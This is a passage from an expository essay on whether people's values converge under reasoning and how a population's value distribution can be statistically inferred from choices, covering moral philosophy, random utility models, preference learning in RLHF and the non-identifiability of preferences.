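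Facts can also change terminal values indirectly. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives the example of someone who enjoys dangerous sports for their own sake, learns that this frightens his family, and tries to lose the desire because he cares more about them. The information affects him only because of something else he already wants, so a person who didn't care about his family could learn the same fact and keep the desire.

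### Smith's claim that rational desires would converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational agents would end up with the same desires. Such agents have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams but thought Williams had neglected the most important part of deliberation, looking for a systematic justification of one's desires. This means adjusting particular desires and general principles to each other until they fit, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Hubin gives an example in which two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. They can't find a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, so they come to want everyone to flourish.

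Smith did not expect rational agents to like the same drinks. The philosopher David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains the claim using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it in any situation where he would like it. His wish not to be cruel is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel. Rational agents could have different tastes and still agree that people should indulge them. But they would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals. Sobel points out that this includes personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, which people often hold without thinking others irrational for not sharing them.

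Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, even on questions that once seemed deadlocked. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends him by arguing that coherent sets of desires are as likely to converge as coherent sets of a priori beliefs, which people can justify without observation. The comparison is most encouraging in mathematics, where people who disagree can usually find a faulty step in someone's proof, but neither Ruth nor Sam has made that kind of mistake.

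Sobel replies that much of the moral agreement in history had little to do with good reasoning. People relied on religious authority, got their facts wrong, or argued with those who were in no position to object. Many also shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, so argument may only have shown them that they already agreed. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which facts and logic brought people from radically different cultures to the same view. Even that would not establish Smith's claim, which covers every possible rational agent. Hubin adds that people might converge because they share a human nature or tend to seek consensus, rather than because they are rational.

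Deliberation could also make people's values diverge. Hubin imagines two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they look for principles to support their views, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a believer in laissez-faire. The same desires might also fit several general principles equally well, just as many theories fit any finite set of observations. Two people could then start with identical desires, deliberate without error and end up wanting different things.

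Smith also held that if rational agents did not converge, nobody would have any normative reasons, meaning considerations that justify acting in some way. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it would mean that whether someone has a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her, depends on what every other rational agent wants.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that his argument for convergence was "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and each reach reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon accepts a theory based on duties. To show that they are not both ideal reasoners, Smith would have to show that one of them started from bad premises. But he can't say which premises are bad without already knowing what is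 desirable, which he had hoped to establish by showing that ideal reasoners converge.

Smith now defends a more limited convergence. He argues that an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, and would do so in a wide range of circumstances. Its own later desires might undermine its earlier plans, and other agents might get in its way. Both dangers would be smaller if all agents wanted everyone to be able to pursue their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that these two desires are part of being an ideal agent and that anyone who lacks them is open to rational criticism. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he defends two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other.

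A Humean can reply that an agent who doesn't care about helping others may be less reliable in Smith's sense without having made any mistake. Smith thinks it paradoxical to say that an agent needs certain desires to act reliably on its reasons but can't be criticized for lacking them. Even on his view, ideal agents can differ in their other desires and lead very different lives. Ruth and Sam could both want to help others and not to interfere with them, and still disagree about pay and free time.

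### Probabilities for moral claims

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts, can argue for convergence in another way. If there is a fact about whether free time matters more than income, Ruth and Sam can each hold a probability that it does, and Aumann's theorem and its successors should apply to those probabilities. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) says the theory can apply to morality when people believe moral questions have objectively correct answers. The agents would still need a common prior. Cowen and Hanson report that some people think a prior is no more open to rational criticism than a utility function. Anyone who holds that view will expect no more agreement about morality than about what to want.

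The theory also requires the agents to agree on what would be true in each possible world and to be unsure only about which world is real. This works for a question like the age of a car. But realists usually think that basic moral truths, like those of mathematics, hold in every possible world. Ruth and Sam could agree about everything that happens in each world and still disagree about what is good in all of them. Including "impossible" worlds, which Cowen and Hanson mention, might help by allowing agents to be uncertain about necessary truths.

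Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, apply Aumann's theorem to Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls thought that reasonable citizens could continue to disagree about the good life while agreeing on fair political rules. Bosworth and Taylor argue that citizens rational and impartial enough to agree on the rules should also agree about the good life. The only plausible exception they find is that claims about the good life may be indexical, meaning their content depends on who makes them. If Ruth means that a busy life is good for her, and Sam means that a quiet life is good for him, both can be right, and the theorem gives neither a reason to change their view.

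Even if Ruth and Sam are talking about the same subject, they would need evidence that bears on moral claims. A philosopher they both respect might say that free time matters more than income, but they would need a reason to trust her. They could check her judgement on cases where they already agree, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but this helps only if the ability to judge those cases correctly also leads people to the right answer in harder ones.

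Bosworth and Taylor suggest another source of evidence, based on Hanson's argument about the origins of priors. People could give more weight to moral views that developed in societies with free discussion than to views that developed under conditions like those that produce Stockholm syndrome. This is reasonable if free discussion leads people towards moral truth, but we would need to know some moral truths already to test whether it does.

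Disagreement might be evidence that people should be less confident. Vavova (2014) examines the argument that people should suspend judgement when their equals disagree, that such disagreement is common in morality, and that people should therefore be agnostic about much of it. She accepts that people should suspend judgement when their equals disagree, but denies that this happens so often in morality. She also notes that this kind of moral scepticism is compatible with there being moral facts. If the argument succeeded, Ruth and Sam might both become unsure without agreeing on anything else.

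### From moral belief to motivation

Agreement about what is good would bring people's values together only if they wanted what they believed to be good. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal as an objection to Smith. Smith's account requires unanimity among fully rational people, so even one who remained unmoved would refute it.

According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) discusses David Lewis's argument that this conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. To see the difficulty, suppose Ruth gives a probability of 1/2 each to a strike happening and to a strike being good, and thinks the two are independent. She then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely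 combinations, so her probability that a strike is good rises to 2/3. If she then learns that the strike is happening, it falls back to 1/2.

According to the thesis, her desire for the strike should fall too. But Lewis assumed that learning that something is true doesn't change how much a person desires it, which would require 2/3 to equal 1/2. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that his assumption conflicts with the standard version of the decision theory he used. Without relying on that assumption, the paper also refutes every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness.

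Hájek and Pettit argue that Lewis's argument can be avoided if goodness is indexical, meaning that what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. This might preserve the link between belief and desire, but Ruth's and Sam's beliefs about what is good would then be about different things, and Aumann's theorem would give them no reason to agree. The realist needs moral facts that are the same for everyone and that motivate everyone who believes them.

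Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people disagree about what is. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, since people also disagree about the size of the universe. A better anti-realist reply to the Bayesian argument is that if Ruth expresses an attitude when she calls income more important, there is no claim for her to assign a probability to, and no evidence could be more likely if her attitude were "true" than if it were "false".

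### Learning one's own values

An anti-realist can still accept that people are sometimes wrong about what they want. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell point out that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. They suggest that people have beliefs about their own values and update these beliefs like any others. The main evidence is reward, by which they mean the brain signals that make an experience feel good or bad.

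Their example is a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so he concludes that he values them. When someone tells him that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Then he hears that they are healthy, and because he already believes that he values health, he raises the estimate without feeling anything. Finally, he reflects that eating any insect would disgust him, whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction. This last step requires him to distinguish an automatic aversion from a value, and another person might count the same disgust as part of what he values.

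This kind of learning makes a person's beliefs about his own values more accurate, but it needn't bring two people's values closer together. Suppose Ruth's and Sam's scores of 0.5 and 3 for a free hour were only their best guesses. After a year of four-day weeks, they might find that an hour is worth 1 point to Ruth and 2.5 to Sam, so their values are closer than they had thought. But they might equally find that their true scores are 0.2 and 4. One person's enjoyment is evidence about another's values only to the extent that the two people are alike.

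Ruth and Sam can come to share accurate beliefs about what each of them wants. Sobel describes a similar agreement, in which everyone agrees about what each agent has reason to do even though the agents want different things. A Humean can fully accept agreement of this kind.

The participants in the 2018 forum discussion at first confused these kinds of agreement. The person who objected that reasoning may not be able to correct terminal values thought the commenter meant that people arrive at their values by updating on what those values should be. The same person then asked whether the claim about convergence might concern only beliefs. In reply, the commenter separated convergence on beliefs from the speculation about learning a population's values. Under this distinction, Ruth and Sam can agree on what share of the workers would choose three free hours over a 5% pay rise and still vote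 on opposite sides.

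## The case that a population's values can be learned

Ruth and Sam could find out how many workers prefer three free hours to a 5% pay rise by offering the choice and counting the answers. But they would need the workforce's value distribution to predict how workers would respond to other offers, such as a choice between two free hours and a 4% rise.

The 2018 conjecture's second premise, that people's values start out as draws from a known distribution, left open whether the observer already knows the shares or has to estimate them. There are three different tasks here:

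- inferring one person's values when the distribution is known, as in the earlier example of the worker who volunteers for overtime;
- estimating an unknown distribution from the choices of many people;
- doing both at once, so that everyone's choices help to interpret each person's.

An observer can sometimes estimate the distribution of values in a population accurately while knowing very little about any one person.

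### Two firms that look alike

Every Friday, workers at two large firms choose between an hour's extra pay and an hour off. At Northgate, every worker is torn and chooses at random, taking the pay half the time. At Southgate, half the workers always take the pay and the other half always take the hour off.

| | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| One week: took the pay | 50% | 50% |
| Two weeks: took the pay both times | 25% | 50% |
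| Two weeks: took the pay once | 50% | 0% |
| Two weeks: never took the pay | 25% | 50% |

An observer who sees only one choice per worker can't tell the firms apart, however many workers they watch. With two choices per worker, ten workers are usually enough, because the chance that ten Northgate workers would all repeat their first choice is only about 1 in 1,000. The observer must know which choices came from the same worker, so weekly totals alone would never be enough to tell the firms apart.

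The comparison also assumes that a torn worker's second choice doesn't depend on the first. If Northgate's workers chose at random in the first week and then repeated that choice out of habit, Northgate would look exactly like Southgate. A worker whose values changed between the two weeks would be mistaken for a torn one.

### What more choices per person reveal

Let *p* be a worker's probability of taking the pay in any week. Her probability of taking it *k* weeks in a row is *p*ᵏ, so the share of workers who do this is the average of *p*ᵏ over the firm. Statisticians call this average the *k*th moment of the distribution of *p*. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. At both firms the first moment is 0.5, but the second is 0.25 at Northgate and 0.5 at Southgate.

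With *t* choices per worker, an observer can estimate only the first *t* moments. At another firm, Eastgate, a quarter of the workers always take the pay, a quarter never do, and half take it 50% of the time. At a different firm, Westgate, half the workers take it 85.4% of the time and the other half 14.6% of the time. The first three moments are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125 at both firms, so an observer with three weeks of choices can't tell the firms apart. Over four weeks, however, about 19% of Eastgate's workers would take the pay exactly twice, compared with about 9% of Westgate's.

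Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, turned this into a general method. They first estimate each moment. A worker who took the pay in three weeks out of five contributes 3/10 to the estimate of the second moment, because five weeks make ten pairs and she took the pay in both weeks of three of those pairs. They then search for the distribution whose moments come closest to the estimates.

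They measure the error by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average shift in people's probabilities that would turn the estimated distribution into the true one. The distance between Eastgate and Westgate, for example, is 0.25. The obvious estimate uses each worker's own record, so someone who took the pay in seven weeks out of ten counts as a 0.7. At Northgate, this estimate would have an error of about 0.12 after ten weeks, and the workers would appear to differ when they are all the same. In the worst case, the error after *t* weeks is of order 1/√*t*, even with unlimited workers.

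With enough people, Tian and colleagues' method has an error of order 1/*t*, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many choices per person, where the obvious method would need a hundred times as many. They also proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4*t*), because distributions like Eastgate's and Westgate's can share their first *t* moments and still be far apart.

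The guaranteed error has a second part, which grows with 3ᵗ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. With ten choices per person, getting this part down to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take roughly 600 trillion people. The method does far better than this guarantee in practice, but higher moments really are hard to estimate.

The question goes back to the 1960s, when the psychologist F. M. Lord wanted to estimate how ability varied among people who had taken a short test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies a method that chooses the distribution under which the observed choices are most probable. For a population of *N*, the method's error is of order 1/*t* when *t* is at most of order log *N*. Beyond that, over a wide range of *t*, the error is of order 1/√(*t* log *N*). No method can improve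 on either rate by more than a constant factor. The earlier method of matching all *t* moments fails once *t* is much larger than log *N*, because the estimates of the high moments become too noisy.

### Tests on real data

Tian and colleagues tried their method on several datasets. The most convincing test used 25,156 airline flights, each with its own probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. Each flight had at least 50 records, enough to estimate the true distribution of these probabilities fairly well. Using only six or ten records per flight, the method recovered a distribution very close to it.

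In another test, researchers used Norwegian Kennel Club data on about 8,000 litters to check whether some dogs are more likely than others to have male puppies. Among litters of at least ten puppies, the first moment was about 0.497 and the second about 0.249. If every litter had a probability of exactly 1/2, these would be 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers concluded that the data were indistinguishable from no variation, although detecting a small variation would take somewhat more data. No single litter could have shown this, since eight males out of ten could easily occur by chance.

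They also estimated the political leanings of 3,116 American counties from the winner in each county at eight presidential elections between 1976 and 2004. This is closer to a study of values, but the assumptions are less plausible. The method treats each county's leaning as fixed for 28 years and its eight results as independent. A national landslide can move hundreds of counties in the same direction. Unlike the flight estimate, this one also could not be checked against a known distribution.

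### From the population back to the person

An observer who has estimated the distribution can use it as a prior for each individual, an approach called empirical Bayes. If a worker took the pay in each of two weeks, an estimate from her record alone would put her probability of taking it at 1. At Northgate, the observer knows from the other workers that her probability is really 0.5 and that she made the same choice twice by chance. At Southgate, one choice would be enough to show that she always takes the pay.

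Eastgate is a less extreme case. A quarter of its workers always take the pay, and an eighth are torn but happen to take it twice (1/2 × 1/4). The odds that a worker who has taken it twice always takes it are 2 to 1, and the probability that she will take it next week is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Westgate has no workers who always take the pay, but the same calculation gives 5/6, because the prediction depends only on the second and third moments. An observer who couldn't tell the two firms apart could get the probability of her next choice right while being wrong about what kind of person she is.

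The statistician Charles Stein found in the 1950s that when someone estimates many unknown quantities from noisy data, moving all the estimates towards their average reduces the expected total squared error. Hierarchical Bayesian models use a similar idea with an explicit prior. The observer starts with probabilities for the possible distributions of values in the population, and uses each new choice to update both those probabilities and his beliefs about the person who made it.

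Suppose Ruth and Sam start with different priors about the distribution. Ruth expects most workers to be torn and Sam expects most to have fixed habits, though neither rules anything out. If they see two choices from each of a very large number of workers, they will come to agree on the first two moments. With only one choice from each, they could disagree about Northgate forever, like the two agents who could never settle whether a source was reliable. The conjecture's second premise can therefore be weaker than it first appears, because the observer needs data that identify the shares but does not need to know them in advance.

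### One question per person

A worker's probability of taking the pay describes her behaviour in only one kind of choice, so an observer has to vary the choices to learn what people value more generally.

In *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) studied what an observer could learn by asking each of many people a single question of the form "do you prefer this or that?" In their model, each person has an ideal point and always prefers the option closer to it. A worker whose ideal working week is 34 hours would choose a 30-hour week over a 40-hour one, because 34 is below the midpoint between them, 35.

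If tastes vary along only one dimension, one answer per person is enough to learn how they are distributed. Say 30% of one group of workers choose 30 hours over 40, and 65% of a separate group choose 36 hours over 42. The midpoints are 35 and 39, so 30% of the workforce have an ideal week below 35 hours, 35% between 35 and 39, and 35% above 39. The observer has learned these shares without asking anyone enough questions to pinpoint their ideal week.

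With two or more dimensions, this generally fails. Suppose half of one group of workers prefer short weeks to long ones, and half of another group prefer working at home to working in the office. Those answers are consistent with half the workforce wanting both short weeks and home working and the other half wanting neither, but also with everyone wanting exactly one of the two. Asking more people won't help if each person answers only one of the questions.

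The answers still limit how common each combination of preferences can be. If 70% prefer short weeks and 60% prefer home working, then at least 30% and at most 60% must prefer both. Tatli and colleagues derive limits of this kind for any set of questions. To get a single estimate, they also assume that similar tastes are about equally common, so that the estimated shares change smoothly from one set of tastes to the next. They tested the approach on films, colours and shoes, with answers about the shoes from 6,000 online workers, and report that it works well. The estimate will be accurate only if the true shares also change roughly smoothly.

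Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak, in *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements*, consider a more informative question, which asks each person how far an item is from their ideal. Here too, one noisy answer per person can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences, though learning any one person's preferences would take several answers.

### Fishburn's example

The same problem arises even when the observer knows how often people choose each option from every possible menu. Economists study this with the random utility model, in which each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random from some distribution. The distribution can describe a population in which each person has a fixed ranking. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, discusses a 1998 example by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. It has four options, which here are a pay rise (*a*),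 free hours (*b*), a bonus (*c*) and extra holiday (*d*).

| | Half the workers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First workforce | *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* | *b* > *a* > *d* > *c* |
| Second workforce | *a* > *b* > *d* > *c* | *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* |

When a menu includes both *a* and *b*, half of each workforce chooses *a* and half chooses *b*. If it includes only one of them, everyone chooses that one. If the choice is between *c* and *d*, each workforce again splits evenly. The two workforces therefore behave identically on every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

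The data show how many workers prefer the pay rise to free hours and how many prefer the bonus to extra holiday, but not whether these are the same workers. This could matter to an employer. A firm that advertised its pay might attract only people who prefer the pay rise to free hours. All of these new workers would choose the bonus over the holiday if they came from the first workforce, and none would if they came from the second.

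With three or fewer options, the choice frequencies always determine the distribution of rankings. With four or more, if every possible ranking has some supporters, another distribution gives the same frequencies.

*Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) shows that every failure of this kind comes from one operation, swapping the lower parts of two groups' rankings. The two groups agree on which options belong at the top but order them differently, and they also order the remaining options differently. Two distributions of rankings give the same choice frequencies exactly when a series of such swaps turns one into the other.

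An observer can therefore restore identification by ruling out enough rankings in advance. He might assume that people lie on a scale from those who care most about money to those who care most about time, and that anyone who prefers the pay rise to free hours also prefers the bonus to extra holiday. That would leave only the first workforce. The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't come from the data. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the share of possible rankings an identified model can allow rapidly approaches zero as the number of options grows, so the observer has to make stronger assumptions.

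A better solution is to observe the same person more than once. If each worker chooses first between *a* and *b* and then between *c* and *d*, everyone who takes the pay rise also takes the bonus in the first workforce, but takes the holiday in the second. Tian and colleagues extended their method to populations in which each person has several such probabilities. With repeated choices of each kind from the same people, they can estimate how the probabilities are related across the population, but they need more people as the number of probabilities grows.

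### Lotteries and rational choice

Another solution uses the conjecture's first premise, that people choose rationally. Suppose a firm offers four tickets, each giving a 50% chance of each of two prizes: pay rise or bonus, pay rise or holiday, free hours or bonus, and free hours or holiday. Someone who maximizes expected utility will choose the ticket with whichever she prefers of a pay rise and free hours, and whichever she prefers of a bonus and a holiday. In the first workforce, some workers will choose the ticket for a pay rise or bonus, and the rest will choose the one for free hours or a holiday. The second workforce will split between the other two tickets, so one choice per worker is enough to tell the workforces apart.

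*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) recounts a 2006 proof by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They showed that if everyone maximizes expected utility, how often people choose each lottery identifies the distribution of preferences. The assumption matters because it makes people's choices between lottery tickets reflect their preferences between the prizes. Without it, a worker who disliked not knowing whether she would get money or time might choose the ticket with the pay rise and the bonus only because both prizes are money.

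*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) gives examples in which identification fails when people follow other theories of choice under risk, and suggests that this is a general problem for such theories. Identification is still possible under some of these theories with extra restrictions or richer data. The 2026 paper describes one new kind of data, random binary choice paths, that is rich enough to identify the distribution.

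Assuming that people are rational therefore lets an observer treat their choices as evidence of what they want, and also reduces the amount of data he needs. But the results assume a particular kind of rationality, and learning the values of people whose choices depart from it is a separate problem.

### Offers with measurable features

Fishburn's workers could rank four separate options in any way at all. In practice, researchers usually describe options by their features, such as how much pay and how many hours they include, and assume that each person gives each feature a certain weight. The most popular model of this kind is the mixed logit. A person who gives two offers total scores of *V*₁ and *V*₂ chooses the first with probability

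e^*V*₁ / (e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂)

and the weights behind the scores vary from person to person. Ruth scores a 5% pay rise at 5 and three free hours at 1.5, so under this model she would take the pay 97% of the time. Sam scores them at 5 and 9, and would take it 2% of the time. The economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000, as *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) reports, that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes.

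Changing the features of the offers can show how people differ, even if each person chooses only once. The table compares three workforces that choose between three free hours and pay rises of different sizes. In one, half the workers are like Ruth and half are like Sam. In the other two, all the workers have the same values and are indifferent between the two offers when the rise is 5%, but one workforce chooses much more erratically than the other.

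| Pay rise offered | Half like Ruth, half like Sam | All the same | All the same, but erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% take it | 50% | 50% |
| 7% | 56% | 88% | 56% |
| 12% | 98% | more than 99% | 69% |

The 5% offer hardly distinguishes between the three workforces. The 7% offer distinguishes the steady workers with identical values from the other two workforces, and the 12% offer distinguishes those two from each other.

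Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that data of this kind determine the whole distribution of weights, whatever its shape. Their proof works even if the features vary only within a small range, so the observer doesn't have to make extreme offers. This is consistent with Fishburn because the mixed logit assumes much more about the workers. It assumes that they add up the features in a known way and that the randomness in their choices has the particular form in the equation.

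A quantity is identified if unlimited data would reveal it, but real data are limited. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) shows that some of the quantities of most interest are hard to estimate in this model. One is the share of people whose weight falls below a given level, such as the share of workers to whom a free hour is worth less than a 1% pay rise. If the distribution of weights could have any shape, the identification of such shares is "necessarily irregular", which means estimates of them can't be relied on to improve at the usual rate as the sample grows.

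Averages and other moments of the weights can be easier to learn. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) gives conditions under which researchers can identify these moments from choices without assuming the logit form. If the weights follow a normal distribution, their means and covariances determine it. Otherwise, several distributions might have the same moments, as Eastgate's and Westgate's did. A normal distribution has a single peak, so a researcher who assumed a normal distribution for a workforce of Ruths and Sams would conclude that the most common view lay somewhere between theirs, even though no worker holds such a view.

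What an observer can learn also depends on who chooses the offers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) compares a passive learner, who sees whatever comparisons come up, with an active one, who chooses them. It assumes a single utility function that adds up weighted features. A passive learner can often predict new choices of the same kind without being able to recover the weights. If workers only ever chose between a 10% pay rise and one free hour, Ruth and Sam would both take the pay, and the observer could predict this perfectly without learning that Sam values free time six times as much. An active learner could offer Sam one hour against a 2% rise, then against 3% or 1% depending on his answer, and so on. If his answers contained no randomness, six questions could narrow the rise he values as much as an hour from a range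 of 0% to 4% to a range about 0.06 percentage points wide.

### Learning from pooled comparisons

Machine learning researchers face a version of this problem when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, has the same form as the logit equation but uses one set of scores for everyone.

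Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this method learns when people differ. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count, which is the basis of a well-known voting rule, is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option.

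In one example, 60% of workers rank three options A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. A's average score is 0.6, because 60% of workers prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B's average is 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. The method gives B the highest score, though most workers prefer A to B. Without C, A would have the highest score, even though nobody prefers C to B.

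The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would have the highest score at 0.6. The comparisons may therefore be less reliable evidence of people's values when people know how the developers will use them.

The method also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would each gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot left this information out, while the other 20% would each gain 10 if it were included. Including it gives a larger average gain (2 units, versus 0.8 for leaving it out), but it gets the lower score because 80% of comparisons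 favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. The usual method does give the right order in some cases, for example if the differences between people affect every option in the same way and independently.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains more generally what the method does when its assumptions are false. A single set of scores can represent only some patterns of preference. For example, if people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, the scores imply that they prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1. When the comparisons don't fit a pattern that scores can represent, the method finds the closest one that scores can represent, by a standard statistical measure. The result may predict the comparisons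 fairly well without describing anyone's values.

### Scores that include disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean score and a variance. The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to another is the probability that a random draw from the first option's distribution is higher than a draw from the second's. The model learns the means and variances that best predict people's comparisons. An option that some people love and others hate should then have a high variance.

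They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which of two answers was more helpful and others had judged which was more harmless. They didn't tell the model which criterion each comparison used. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect that information was missing.

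They also looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Distributional models did slightly worse, at 31% and 32%, when the researchers used their average scores. When they used the low end of each answer's score distribution instead, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Keeping track of disagreement can therefore be useful, but most of the benefit came from the cautious choice to judge answers by their low-end scores.

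The method still doesn't recover the value distribution. It gives each answer a separate distribution of scores, so it doesn't show whether the people who like one answer also like another. Fishburn's data left this out too. The method also can't separate disagreement from indecision, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both differences between people and randomness in a single person's judgements as hidden context. If each rater at Northgate and Southgate made one anonymous comparison between the pay and the hour off, the two firms would supply identical data, and the model would learn the same scores for both. A developer could tell the firms apart by asking each rater twice and recording which answers came from the same person.

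## The case that behaviour does not reveal values

The methods for learning a workforce's values all assume that the observer knows how people's choices depend on what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that without this assumption, an observer could not narrow down a person's values at all, even by knowing what the person would do in every possible situation.

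In their model, a person has a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, much like a utility function. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of planner and reward function could have produced.

### Three explanations of one choice

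Suppose Ruth takes a 5% pay rise instead of three free hours. The table gives three explanations.

| How Ruth plans | Score for the pay rise | Score for the free hours |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the option with the highest score | 5 | 1.5 |
| She chooses the option with the lowest score | −5 | −1.5 |
| She takes the pay out of habit, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations predict that Ruth will take the pay. But someone who wanted to do her a favour should give her the pay if she always chooses the option with the highest score, and the free hours if she always chooses the one with the lowest. If she acts only from habit, neither would do her any good.

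Changing the offers doesn't reveal Ruth's values. If the pay rise were only 1%, she would take the free hours whether she chooses the option with the highest score or has the opposite scores and chooses the lowest. A longer list of habits could also match any choices she makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits a person's behaviour when combined with some planner. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce the observed behaviour. But some of the other combinations are believable. Ruth might value free time as much as Sam does, at three points an hour, but always underestimate by a factor of six how much she will enjoy it. She would then make the same choices as someone who values it at half a point.

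They also cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how much harm this ignorance could do. Whatever a machine does on Ruth's behalf, she might have a reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if the machine can't tell whether she wants pay or free time, it could toss a coin, and on average she would lose half the difference in value to her between the two. If it always gave her the pay, she might lose the whole difference.

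In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a theory that tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could distinguish that theory from general relativity, but choosing between them wouldn't change physicists' predictions. The explanations of Ruth's behaviour also make the same predictions, so each new choice has a Bayes factor of 1 between them. But they have different implications for what would be good for her.

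A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a more realistic example. Someone who can't wake up without coffee might really prefer to drink less of it, so a machine could reasonably treat some of his coffee drinking as a mistake. But a machine might infer that people who have never tried heroin are making a mistake, because once they tried it they would behave as if they wanted it. Either inference can fit everything people do, given a suitable account of how they are irrational.

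### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. They then argue that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation could be:

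1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that together produce Ruth's behaviour. A short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns this program into one that describes her behaviour.
2. A few more short instructions turn the description of her behaviour into an absurd explanation. One such explanation is that she wants nothing and follows a fixed list of habits. Another is that she gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and always chooses the highest score. A third reverses both the scores and the way she chooses.
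3. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

One short instruction also turns any explanation into its opposite by reversing all the scores and making the planner reverse them back. Ruth's true values and their exact opposites are therefore almost equally complex.

The length of an instruction depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the steps above are short. They argue that considering a program's running time would not solve the problem either.

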